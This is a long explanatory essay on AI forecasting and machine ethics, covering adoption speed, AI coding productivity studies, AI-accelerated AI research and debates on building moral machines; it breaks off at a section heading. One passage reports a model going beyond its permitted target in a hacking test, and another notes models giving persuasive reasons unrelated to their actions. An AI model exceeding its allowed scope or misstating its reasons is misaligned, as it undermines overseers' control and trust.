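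The gaps that have closed may give too favourable a picture of overall progress. Every test needs a way to score answers, and developers can train systems on whatever they can score. The abilities that researchers can measure are therefore likely to improve faster than those they can't. A sceptic who predicts that AI will fail a particular test will probably be proved wrong within a year or two, as several have been. The same sceptic could still be right about work that hardly anyone has found a good way to score, such as managing a difficult colleague or judging which of two research programmes will matter in twenty years.

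## How fast AI changes work and research in practice

Tests use tasks prepared in advance, but a firm has to fit an AI system into its existing work, which usually takes longer. Some researchers therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however quickly the models improve. Others expect AI to speed up its own development, because staff at AI companies use new models almost at once.

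### Why adoption may take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but gradually. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. In an example from a review in the online law journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

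Safety concerns slow the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier reviewed about fifty uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on regression, a decades-old statistical technique, partly because simple models are easier to check. More complicated models can fail unexpectedly. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

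Another obstacle is that much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten, so an AI system has to pick it up through use, perhaps separately in each firm. Practice in the real world is also slow when mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than twenty years because every round had to be safe enough for public roads.

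Firms may also have to reorganise before they gain much. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had hardly affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. Generative AI has spread faster than electricity did by some measures, with 40% of American adults using it by August 2024. But most used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

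These are good reasons, but the comparison with electricity may exaggerate the delay. Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent can learn how a factory works by reading the manuals and asking colleagues questions. The figures on working hours also date from before agents could do much. Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow change as the median outcome and give no probabilities. But their argument doesn't require AI to stay weak. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* applies it even to AI that improves itself, because benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system.

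### A company that set out to double its output

Software is a useful test because programmers have taken up AI faster than almost anyone else. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company counted pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits for others to check before they are added to the main program. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

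AI probably did not cause all of this increase. To estimate its share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed in the same months. This removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone at once, such as pressure from management. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Roughly a quarter of the gain came when a developer first used AI, and the rest built up with use. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other methods gave average gains from adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

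The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer code, but by only 12% in code from before 2022. This difference roughly fits the argument about unwritten knowledge, although the newer code also used more modern programming languages.

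The extra code left each reviewer with about twice as many pull requests to handle, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the checking. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This could mean that the automated reviews work well, or that any harm takes longer to appear.

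He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case because it paid for AI tools without limits, and they treat the result as an upper bound for the industry at the time. The study ended five months before Astra's release, so later models may do better.

### From code to finished software

A developer can write far more code without finishing much more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with current non-users would have been unreliable, because many people who appear not to use AI use it privately.

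The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised the number of commits (recorded sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product:

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output with all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output before |
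|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links, the steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model has only one step, where AI supplies $X$ and people supply $H$, both starting at 1 and equally important. Output is then

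$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

The exponent of $-3$ comes from $1 - 1/0.25$. If AI supplies 17.3 times as much and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 26%, and even unlimited AI would barely raise it further. With an elasticity of 1 instead of 0.25, the same increase in AI would have quadrupled output.

App stores show an even weaker effect. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find the good ones, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use. Counting releases also gives one with ten new features the same weight as one with a single fix.

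### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A simple formula shows why a large gain on one part of a job can make little difference to the whole. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share $s$ of it $k$ times faster. The remaining share, $1-s$, takes as long as before, so the job now takes $(1-s) + s/k$, and

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}.$$

If half the work goes ten times faster, the whole job goes $1/(0.5 + 0.05) \approx 1.8$ times faster. Even if AI did that half instantly, the job would go only twice as fast.

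To make a job ten times faster overall, AI has to speed up at least 90% of the work, and 90% is enough only if AI does that part instantly. The share rises to about 91% if AI does its part a hundred times faster, and to 100% if it does its part ten times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
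| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The blogger Dubach applies it to programming and estimates that writing code makes up 25% to 35% of the work of making software. If coding were instant, the whole process would be 1.3 to 1.5 times faster, which is close to the rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues found.

The table also shows why small gains so far are weak evidence of small gains later. When AI is a hundred times faster, automating 80% of the work instead of half raises the speed-up from 2 to 4.8, while automating 99% instead of 90% raises it from 9 to 50. Most of the benefit comes when people have almost nothing left to do, so a firm could see modest gains for years before they became very large. But we can't tell from the formula when the last 10% will be automated, or whether it will be.

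Bottlenecks also change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review took over some of the work that had delayed developers, and people reviewed less thoroughly. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A firm can therefore get past a bottleneck by automating it or by taking less care, and output figures look the same either way until something goes wrong.

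### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies face fewer of these obstacles. Their researchers want to use new models immediately and can often check the results by running code. If AI makes them faster, they can build better AI sooner, which may make them faster still. This is the main reason some forecasters expect human-level AI within a few years.

OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems, but 25% for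 writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Research as a whole would speed up by less, because experiments still take time to run. If people's work and experiments each take up half the total time without agents, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of 1.25 times.

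METR's estimate for Anthropic is higher. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company in the autumn of 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

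The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

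METR guessed that about 80% of this acceleration comes from AI, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence. Larger training runs could produce a similar rise. Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, partly because the strong results of Anthropic's Claude Mythos might have come from an increase in computing that the company could not sustain.

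Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the details could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's estimate is still the best available, since its staff saw far more than anyone else outside the company, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

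### The forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used it to bring their forecasts forward. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

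The group reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending people's own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the versions that match METR's estimate. Several of these methods depend on figures from one company over a short period, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

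Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, although they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also warn that people may overstate how much AI helps them. They could not work out why their August model had been so wrong about the speed of research, which makes it harder to know whether the repaired version will do better.

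The forecast depends on whether the acceleration will compound. Suppose human-level AI needs as much further progress as the old pace would have delivered in 20 years. At a steady double pace it takes 10 years, and a century's worth takes 50. But if the pace starts at double and then doubles again every year, the progress made in $T$ years, measured in years at the old pace, is

$$\int_0^T 2 \cdot 2^t\,dt = \frac{2(2^T - 1)}{\ln 2}.$$

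Twenty years' worth of progress then takes 3 years, and a hundred years' worth takes just over 5. When progress compounds this fast, it hardly matters whether human-level AI was originally decades or a century away.

There is a little evidence for compounding. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, and one version of their model assumes a factor of 1.2 for May. At that rate, the factor would double every year. But two uncertain estimates are weak evidence of a trend. If the figure of 1.4 for all developers is closer to the truth, and AI causes 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution is a factor of only about 1.3 ($1.4^{0.8}$).

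Ajeya Cotra, who made the forecast from biological anchors, takes compounding seriously. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, since developers have long used AI to build AI. They add that researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, so more research may not bring many new ideas.

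Limits on chips and electricity could also stop the compounding, since faster research doesn't remove them quickly. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so the doubled pace may not extend to other kinds of work.

### When the ability exists and when people use it

Forecasts of slow change often combine two dates, the year when machines can do something and the year when most people who could use them for it are doing so. Two people might both expect AI to transform work in the 2060s, one because they expect capable machines in 2035 and then thirty years of adoption, the other because they expect capable machines only in 2058 but very quick adoption. Their forecasts for human-level AI differ by more than twenty years.

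Narayanan and Kapoor mostly forecast how AI will be used, while Lifland and colleagues mostly forecast what it will be able to do. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore exist in 2027 even if hospitals and courts take until the 2050s to change how they work. The HLMI and FAOL questions are also about ability, so evidence that firms adopt technology slowly isn't by itself a reason to expect HLMI or FAOL later.

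The two dates partly depend on each other. When a machine can learn a job only by doing it, slow adoption also delays the ability, as happened with driverless cars. Greater ability can also speed adoption. If an AI system could learn a firm's unwritten habits as a new employee does, the firm would not have to write them down or redesign its offices first, and adoption might take years rather than the decades electricity took. Regulators would still need time to trust the system with dangerous work, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should take that time.

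Even if adoption is slow, the moral questions arise before capable machines exist. Officials already use predictions of criminal risk and child mistreatment when making decisions about people's lives, and most of the programs that make these predictions are simple regressions with no general intelligence.

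## Whether a machine can be made moral before it is as intelligent as a person

A program that predicts which children are at risk of mistreatment can change a family's life, but the officials who use it have to do all the moral thinking. Machine ethicists want machines to do some of it. They have to wait for human-level AI if good moral judgement requires the full range of human intelligence, but not if it requires much less.

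Most of the founders of machine ethics thought moral judgement came in degrees, but this version of the dilemma assumes that a machine either has it or doesn't.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor proposed the best-known classification in 2006, and his 2009 paper *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* illustrates it with familiar machines. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended it. Even a digital watch counts if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has moral considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine pays out the right amount and limits daily withdrawals, but nothing in its program represents honesty or theft.

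An *explicit ethical agent* can pick out the morally relevant information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* can do this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). Normal adults are the main example.

Moor thought the field should aim for explicit agents, because full agents might never exist and implicit ones were too modest a goal. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) accepted that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree. A car that brakes for every obstacle is an implicit agent. If its designers add a comparison between hitting a dog and injuring a passenger, then a few more such comparisons, the car gradually becomes an explicit agent.

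The philosopher Anthony Beavers objected that Moor's scheme takes human beings as the standard. According to *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* (2021), Beavers would call any agent moral if it "does the right thing morally, however determined", and keep responsible moral agents as a separate category. By that test, a machine could be moral in one narrow job without understanding anything about morality.

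### Autonomy and moral sensitivity

Wallach and Allen replace the four kinds with two scales, which Yale Scientific's *Machine Morality* explains. Autonomy is what a machine has the power to do. Moral sensitivity is how much of the morally relevant information it can take into account. A hammer is at zero on both. A machine can also be high on one scale and low on the other:

| Machine | Autonomy | Moral sensitivity | Moor's kind |
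|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Very low: it turns the heating on and off | None: it registers only temperature | Ethical impact |
| Aircraft autopilot | High: it flies the plane for hours | Low: it has fixed safety limits | Implicit |
| Program that advises doctors on informed consent | None: the doctor decides | Moderate: it compares several moral duties | Explicit |
| Care robot that responds when a patient refuses medicine | Moderate: it can remind, wait or call a nurse | Moderate: it weighs the patient's wishes against the likely harm | Explicit |
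| Adult human | Full | Full | Full |

While a machine is low on both scales, its designers can foresee every situation it will meet and program a response to each. Wallach calls this operational morality, and all the moral responsibility stays with the people who design and use the machine. This approach soon fails as the number of relevant facts grows. Suppose the right response when a patient refuses a pill depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient is confused or has already missed a dose. A careful team could check all 1,024 combinations, but forty such facts would give about a trillion, which is too many to check.

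Beyond that point the machine needs functional morality. *Moral Machines Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, a review of Wallach and Allen's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes their description of moral agents as ones that monitor and regulate their behaviour in view of the harm they may cause and the duties they may neglect. This description does not require consciousness, so a machine could meet it.

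Wallach and Allen argue that functional morality is possible because a machine doesn't have to copy human moral thinking, only respond to the considerations that matter in its own job. They argue that it is needed now because machines already act in situations nobody planned for. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach presents a choice between giving autonomous machines some capacity for moral decisions and stopping their spread into work such as warfare and care. He adds that this choice remains even if machines can never be true moral agents. He told Yale Scientific that full moral agency was far off but that it was not too early to take these questions seriously, since moral decision-making extends ordinary engineering safety to more autonomous machines.

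### Whether ethics requires "all of AI"

The case for waiting is that moral judgement depends on almost every other mental ability:

1. To judge well, an agent has to notice what matters morally in a situation, and almost any detail can matter.
2. Noticing it takes common sense, knowledge of people's feelings and an understanding of social life.
3. A machine with all of these would already be more or less at human level.
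4. So nobody can build a moral machine much before human-level AI.

Drew McDermott is the best-known defender of the view that a machine cannot be made moral before it is as intelligent as a person. In *What Matters to a Machine?* (2011), a chapter in a collection edited by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, he argued that automating ethical behaviour requires "solving all of AI", and that even this might not be enough.

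The philosopher Jonathan Dancy supports the first step in an online exchange about Allen's essay *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011). He points out that a slight difference between two situations can change what a person ought to do, and that no rules seem to determine how. For example, there are no general criteria for negligence, yet a jury that understands the concept can recognise negligence case by case. Wallach describes a related difficulty he calls the frames problem. Before a machine can apply any moral principle, it has to recognise that its situation is morally significant, and then judge whether it has enough information to act.

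The argument may appeal to people partly because it is easy to confuse with a different claim. Boyles (2018), in *A Case for Machine Ethics in Modeling Human-Level Intelligent Agents*, reasons that human-level AI must include moral reasoning, because moral reasoning is a central human ability. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that moral reasoning requires human-level AI. A human-level machine would also have to be able to play chess, but a program without human-level intelligence beat the world chess champion in 1997.

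The third step is the weak one, because different jobs need different abilities. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*, an article in the journal *AI & Society*, concludes that whether moral machines would need every human mental faculty depends largely on where they work. A financial system could calculate effects on people's welfare without any emotional intelligence, but a care robot has to read its patient's mood. Moor's example is a machine that distributes aid after a disaster. It would have to decide whom to help first, but it would not need to understand jealousy or table manners, and it might do better than the disorganised relief effort after Hurricane Katrina.

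Allen similarly tells Dancy that the choice isn't all or nothing. He agrees that subtle moral judgement is as hard to build as other kinds of subtle judgement, and sees this as a reason to think AI enthusiasts are too optimistic. But he would need a detailed case about the risks before giving up on something more limited.

In 2009 Moor called the lack of common sense probably the most serious objection to his project. The objection is much less serious now, because language models answer written common-sense questions about as well as people do, though they remain below human level in other ways. So a machine can have a good part of what the second step requires without being at human level, which McDermott did not allow for in his argument. His argument still applies to robots to some extent, because models often miscount objects or misjudge their positions, and good moral reasoning won't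 help a care robot that has miscounted the pills in a box.

The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. The more general ability a machine has, the more situations it can judge well, and a machine able to handle any moral problem a person might bring would probably have to be close to human level. But designers who want a machine with good judgement in one hospital ward don't have to wait for human-level intelligence.

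### Moral reasoning without temptation

McDermott's other objection would apply even to a very intelligent machine. He set it out in a 2008 conference paper, *Why Ethics Is a High Hurdle for AI*, which Wallach and Allen quote in their book (Tavani, 2011, *Can we Develop Artificial Agents Capable of Making Good Moral Decisions?*). McDermott separates ethical reasoning from ethical decision-making. Ethical reasoning is very difficult because it involves drawing analogies and applying vague, conflicting principles, but it is otherwise much like other reasoning. To make an ethical decision, an agent must also know what an ethical conflict is, which for McDermott means a clash between self-interest and what ethics requires. Programs lack the right kind of self-interest, so giving an ethical reasoner the power to act would not make it an ethical decision-maker.

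In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with the two founders of the machine ethics programme, Michael Anderson says that a robot has a duty to maintain itself as well as duties to its user. He says a robot with a low battery should recharge when nothing else is pressing, but not if the user would come to great harm in the meantime. McDermott would presumably call this a scheduling problem. The robot isn't tempted to recharge, so it has nothing to overcome when it stays with the user.

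Moor sees no reason why a moral agent should need temptations. People have selfish impulses to resist, but designers could build robots that are "more like angels than we are". Nobody denies that a chess program plays chess well, even though it lacks free will.

Moor's reply is enough for functional morality. A patient who has fallen needs the robot to stay and call for help, and it makes no difference to her whether the robot struggled with the decision. McDermott may still well be right about what it takes to deserve praise for a decision.

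Real machines may not be like Moor's angels. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, which can conflict with the limits its developers set. In OpenAI's hacking test, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond the permitted target. This creates much the same practical problem as self-interest, though it isn't self-interest in McDermott's sense. A designer who assumed that machines have no temptations might overlook the problem.

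### What machine ethics cannot guarantee

In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), Miles Brundage, who later made the bet with Gary Marcus, accepts that machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely in some situations. But he argues that it can't guarantee good behaviour because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world.

The first is clear whenever thoughtful people disagree, since some of them will think whatever the machine does is wrong. A calculation illustrates the other two. Suppose a robot tries to choose the action with the best overall consequences and has ten options every minute. Looking half an hour ahead, it faces $10^{30}$ possible sequences of actions, even without considering how people might respond. It has to stop looking ahead at some point, and it may miss harm that comes soon after.

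Moor answers that people don't have a perfect procedure for making moral decisions either, and that a robot needs only to be competent. This argument is reasonable for one robot but weaker for many copies of it. A care robot that made 1,000 morally significant choices a year and got 99.9% of them right would make one mistake a year, which would be an admirable record for a nurse. A hundred thousand identical robots would make 100,000 mistakes a year, and if they share a fault, many of those will be the same mistake. Human errors vary more from person to person, so colleagues have a better chance of catching them.

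Michael Anderson seems to want the guarantee that Brundage considers impossible. In the 2021 interview, Anderson doubts that anyone will be able to guarantee ethical behaviour from systems that learn from unvetted data, and thinks people are unlikely to accept such systems without a guarantee. His doubt was justified, but he was wrong about acceptance, since generative AI has spread widely without one.

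Brundage also argues that even a complete technical solution would not be enough to ensure good results for society. A hospital could buy scrupulously moral care robots and use them as an excuse to dismiss most of its nurses, leaving its patients lonelier. A more cynical commenter on Allen's essay, who had run an engineering department for over thirty years, expected company lawyers and public relations consultants to make all these decisions, with engineers and philosophers having no say. Both points show that good outcomes require more than good machines, and this would be true even if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, but neither is a reason to build machines with worse judgement.

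### Whether machines should have a moral role

A designer could accept that functional morality is possible and still see no good reason to build it. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) examines the usual reasons. Supporters say that moral machines are inevitable, that they would prevent harm and immoral use, that the public won't trust machines that lack morality, that moral machines would reason better than people, and that building them would teach us about human morality.

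Van Wynsberghe and Robbins dispute the claim that moral machines are inevitable by distinguishing between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. Corti, their example, is a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the human operator when a caller may be having a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the operator makes the decision. Wallach offers a choice between moral machines and no autonomous machines, but people can also use a machine in sensitive work and keep the moral decisions for themselves.

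Eight machine ethicists and commentators replied in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. They disagreed about which of the reasons were good and agreed mainly that the research was worth doing. Alan Winfield doubts that anyone should use moral machines in the real world, but studies them to find out what moral behaviour requires. The Andersons want people to keep making the decisions wherever the ethics is disputed. They think the spread of machines whose actions matter morally is inevitable, and that this creates the need for machine ethics.

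Fabio Fossa's reply is probably the best. He argues that whether a machine has a moral role depends on its task. If a job takes moral judgement when a person does it, handing the whole job to an autonomous machine hands over the judgement too, whatever the designers call it. Ben Byford adds that people sometimes can't keep the decision for themselves because it must be made too quickly. For example, a passenger who has been reading for an hour can't take over a driverless car in half a second.

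Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that autonomy doesn't always call for moral reasoning, but their alternative of having a person decide works only where that person has the time and attention. As machines do more, people can run short of both. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of the code changes as output grew. A hospital that starts with a nurse approving every decision by a care robot could easily end up with nurses reviewing only some of them.

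Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, suggests giving a robot limited moral freedom, so that it could adapt its care to a patient's values, but only within situations chosen in advance. He would not give a surgical robot even that much, because a change of plan during an operation could injure the patient. Moor adds that competence isn't the only test, since someone would probably rather choose her own dinner even if a robot might be able to choose it for her.

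### Overpopulation on Mars

Functional morality concerns machines that exist now or will exist soon, so the case for it hardly depends on when human-level AI arrives. The date matters much more for work on the morals of human-level machines. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that there might be a problem one day, but nobody has landed there yet, and more immediate problems deserve the effort.

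*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of such arguments, quotes a reply from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell objects to the comparison because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while the world is already spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

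Russell also argues that when to start depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to act. This is the stronger of Russell's two points, because it holds even if human-level AI is fifty years away. But the asteroid comparison favors his side, because astronomers would know the asteroid's path and composition, whereas nobody knows what a human-level machine will be like. Ng objects partly that the future is too uncertain for useful preparation.

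### When early work is worth more

The philosopher Toby Ord analysed this trade-off in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014). He asks when a given amount of work does the most good if the danger is still decades away. One of the five effects he considers, nearsightedness, favours waiting because the further off a problem is, the harder it is to see which work will help, so some early work will turn out to be useless.

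Four other considerations favour starting early, at least for some kinds of work. A field's direction is easier to change before people have committed money and careers to it. People who improve their skills early can use them for longer. Recruiting compounds. If everyone working on a problem brings in one more person every five years, one person in 2026 becomes sixteen by 2046. And some research has many steps that must be done in order, so hiring a thousand people at the last moment can't make up for a late start.

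Ord concludes that people should put more of their early effort into choosing a direction, building skills and enlarging the field, and leave more of the detailed research for later. For machine ethics, this would mean training people who understand both philosophy and computing long before anyone writes a moral code for a human-level machine.

The expert panel's forecast from spring 2026 gives a rough idea of the possible consequences of a delay. Suppose it takes twenty years to work out how to design a human-level machine with good moral judgement. That is a reasonable guess, since the Andersons presented their first paper on machine ethics in 2004, and fifteen years later Poulsen and colleagues still described the field as in its infancy.

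The panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Let $G(y)$ be this conditional probability for year $y$, with straight lines between the given points. The chance that AGI arrives before the programme finishes is then $0.8 \times G(y)$, where $y$ is the year it finishes. A programme that begins in 2026 finishes in 2046:

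$$0.8 \times \left(0.25 + 0.25 \times \tfrac{7}{11}\right) \approx 33\%.$$

One that begins in 2036 finishes in 2056:

$$0.8 \times \left(0.50 + 0.25 \times \tfrac{6}{15}\right) = 48\%.$$

Waiting ten years therefore raises the chance of being too late by about 15 percentage points. To keep that chance at 20%, a programme that begins in 2026 would have to finish in thirteen years instead of twenty, by 2039.

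Someone who expects human-level AI much later loses less by waiting. On the survey's curve for the full automation of labour, which reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% only in 2110, a twenty-year programme has a below 20% chance of being overtaken if it starts in 2026 and about a 23% chance if it starts in 2036. People who expect AI to automate all office work before 2028 should expect such a programme to be too late whenever it starts, and should look for work that produces results within a year or two. The date of human-level AI therefore affects what kind of preparation makes sense at least as much as whether to prepare.

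These figures are only as reliable as the forecasts behind them, and the panel answered before GPT-6 Astra came out. An unfinished programme also counts as a failure in these figures, although fifteen years of good work would probably be much better than none.

### Early work on the wrong kind of machine

Starting early on moral machines helps only if the work still applies to the machines that are eventually built. Michael Littman, an AI researcher whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, compared designing specific safety mechanisms for AGI to engineering airbags "before we've thought of the idea of cars". Robin Hanson similarly thinks that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI already exists, so researchers can develop safety and capability together. That is true, but it doesn't show that safety methods that work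 on today's systems will work on very different ones.

The history of machine ethics gives Littman's objection some support. In 2009 Moor thought the best way to give robots ethical knowledge might be "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers write a long script for selecting and processing moral information, though he mentioned training a neural network as an alternative. Language models are trained neural networks and have no script of the kind Moor had in mind, so anyone who spent the 2000s perfecting such scripts was, in a sense, preparing for the wrong kind of machine. Dancy made a better guess in the 2011 exchange, when he suggested that networks might learn from past cases much as children do, and that engineers might then copy the competence from one machine to another.

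Work that did not depend on a particular design has lasted better. Moor's four kinds of ethical agent apply to language models as easily as to robots with scripts. His proposal to test a machine by judging the reasons it gives for its decisions also still applies, although a model can now give a persuasive reason that had little to do with what it did. Neural networks have not changed the question of which decisions people should keep for themselves.

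Early work can also be worth doing when it will probably miss. Let $r$ be the chance that a year of work done now still applies when human-level AI is close, and let $m$ be the number of late years it is then worth, because other people have had time to learn from it and build on it. The early year is the better choice if

$$r \times m > 1.$$

If $m$ is 3, the work needs only a one in three chance of still applying. Training people or working out which decisions to delegate probably meets that threshold, but a detailed moral code for an unknown machine probably doesn't.

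The Andersons reduced the risk in another way, by keeping to immediate, practical problems. Michael Anderson says they did this deliberately, because most people at the time regarded moral machines as science fiction and he hoped to convince them that the need was real. This also let them test their ideas on working programs and find out within months, rather than decades, whether the ideas suited the machine.

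## Machines that have been built to make or respect moral judgements

The Andersons had working programs twenty years ago, and these are a good test of whether anyone can build useful moral machines long before human-level AI. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes an early one called JEREMY, which followed the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus displeasure for everyone it affects. For each person an action affected, the user estimated the pleasure on a scale from −2 to 2 and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplied the two numbers and added up the results for each action.

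The arithmetic was easy, but Bentham's principle can justify killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject. The Andersons and Armen turned instead to W. D. Ross, who thought people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override any of them. Ross relied on intuition to judge which duty is stronger in a particular case. The team wanted a program to learn this from cases that ethicists agree on.

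### MedEthEx and the refused antibiotic

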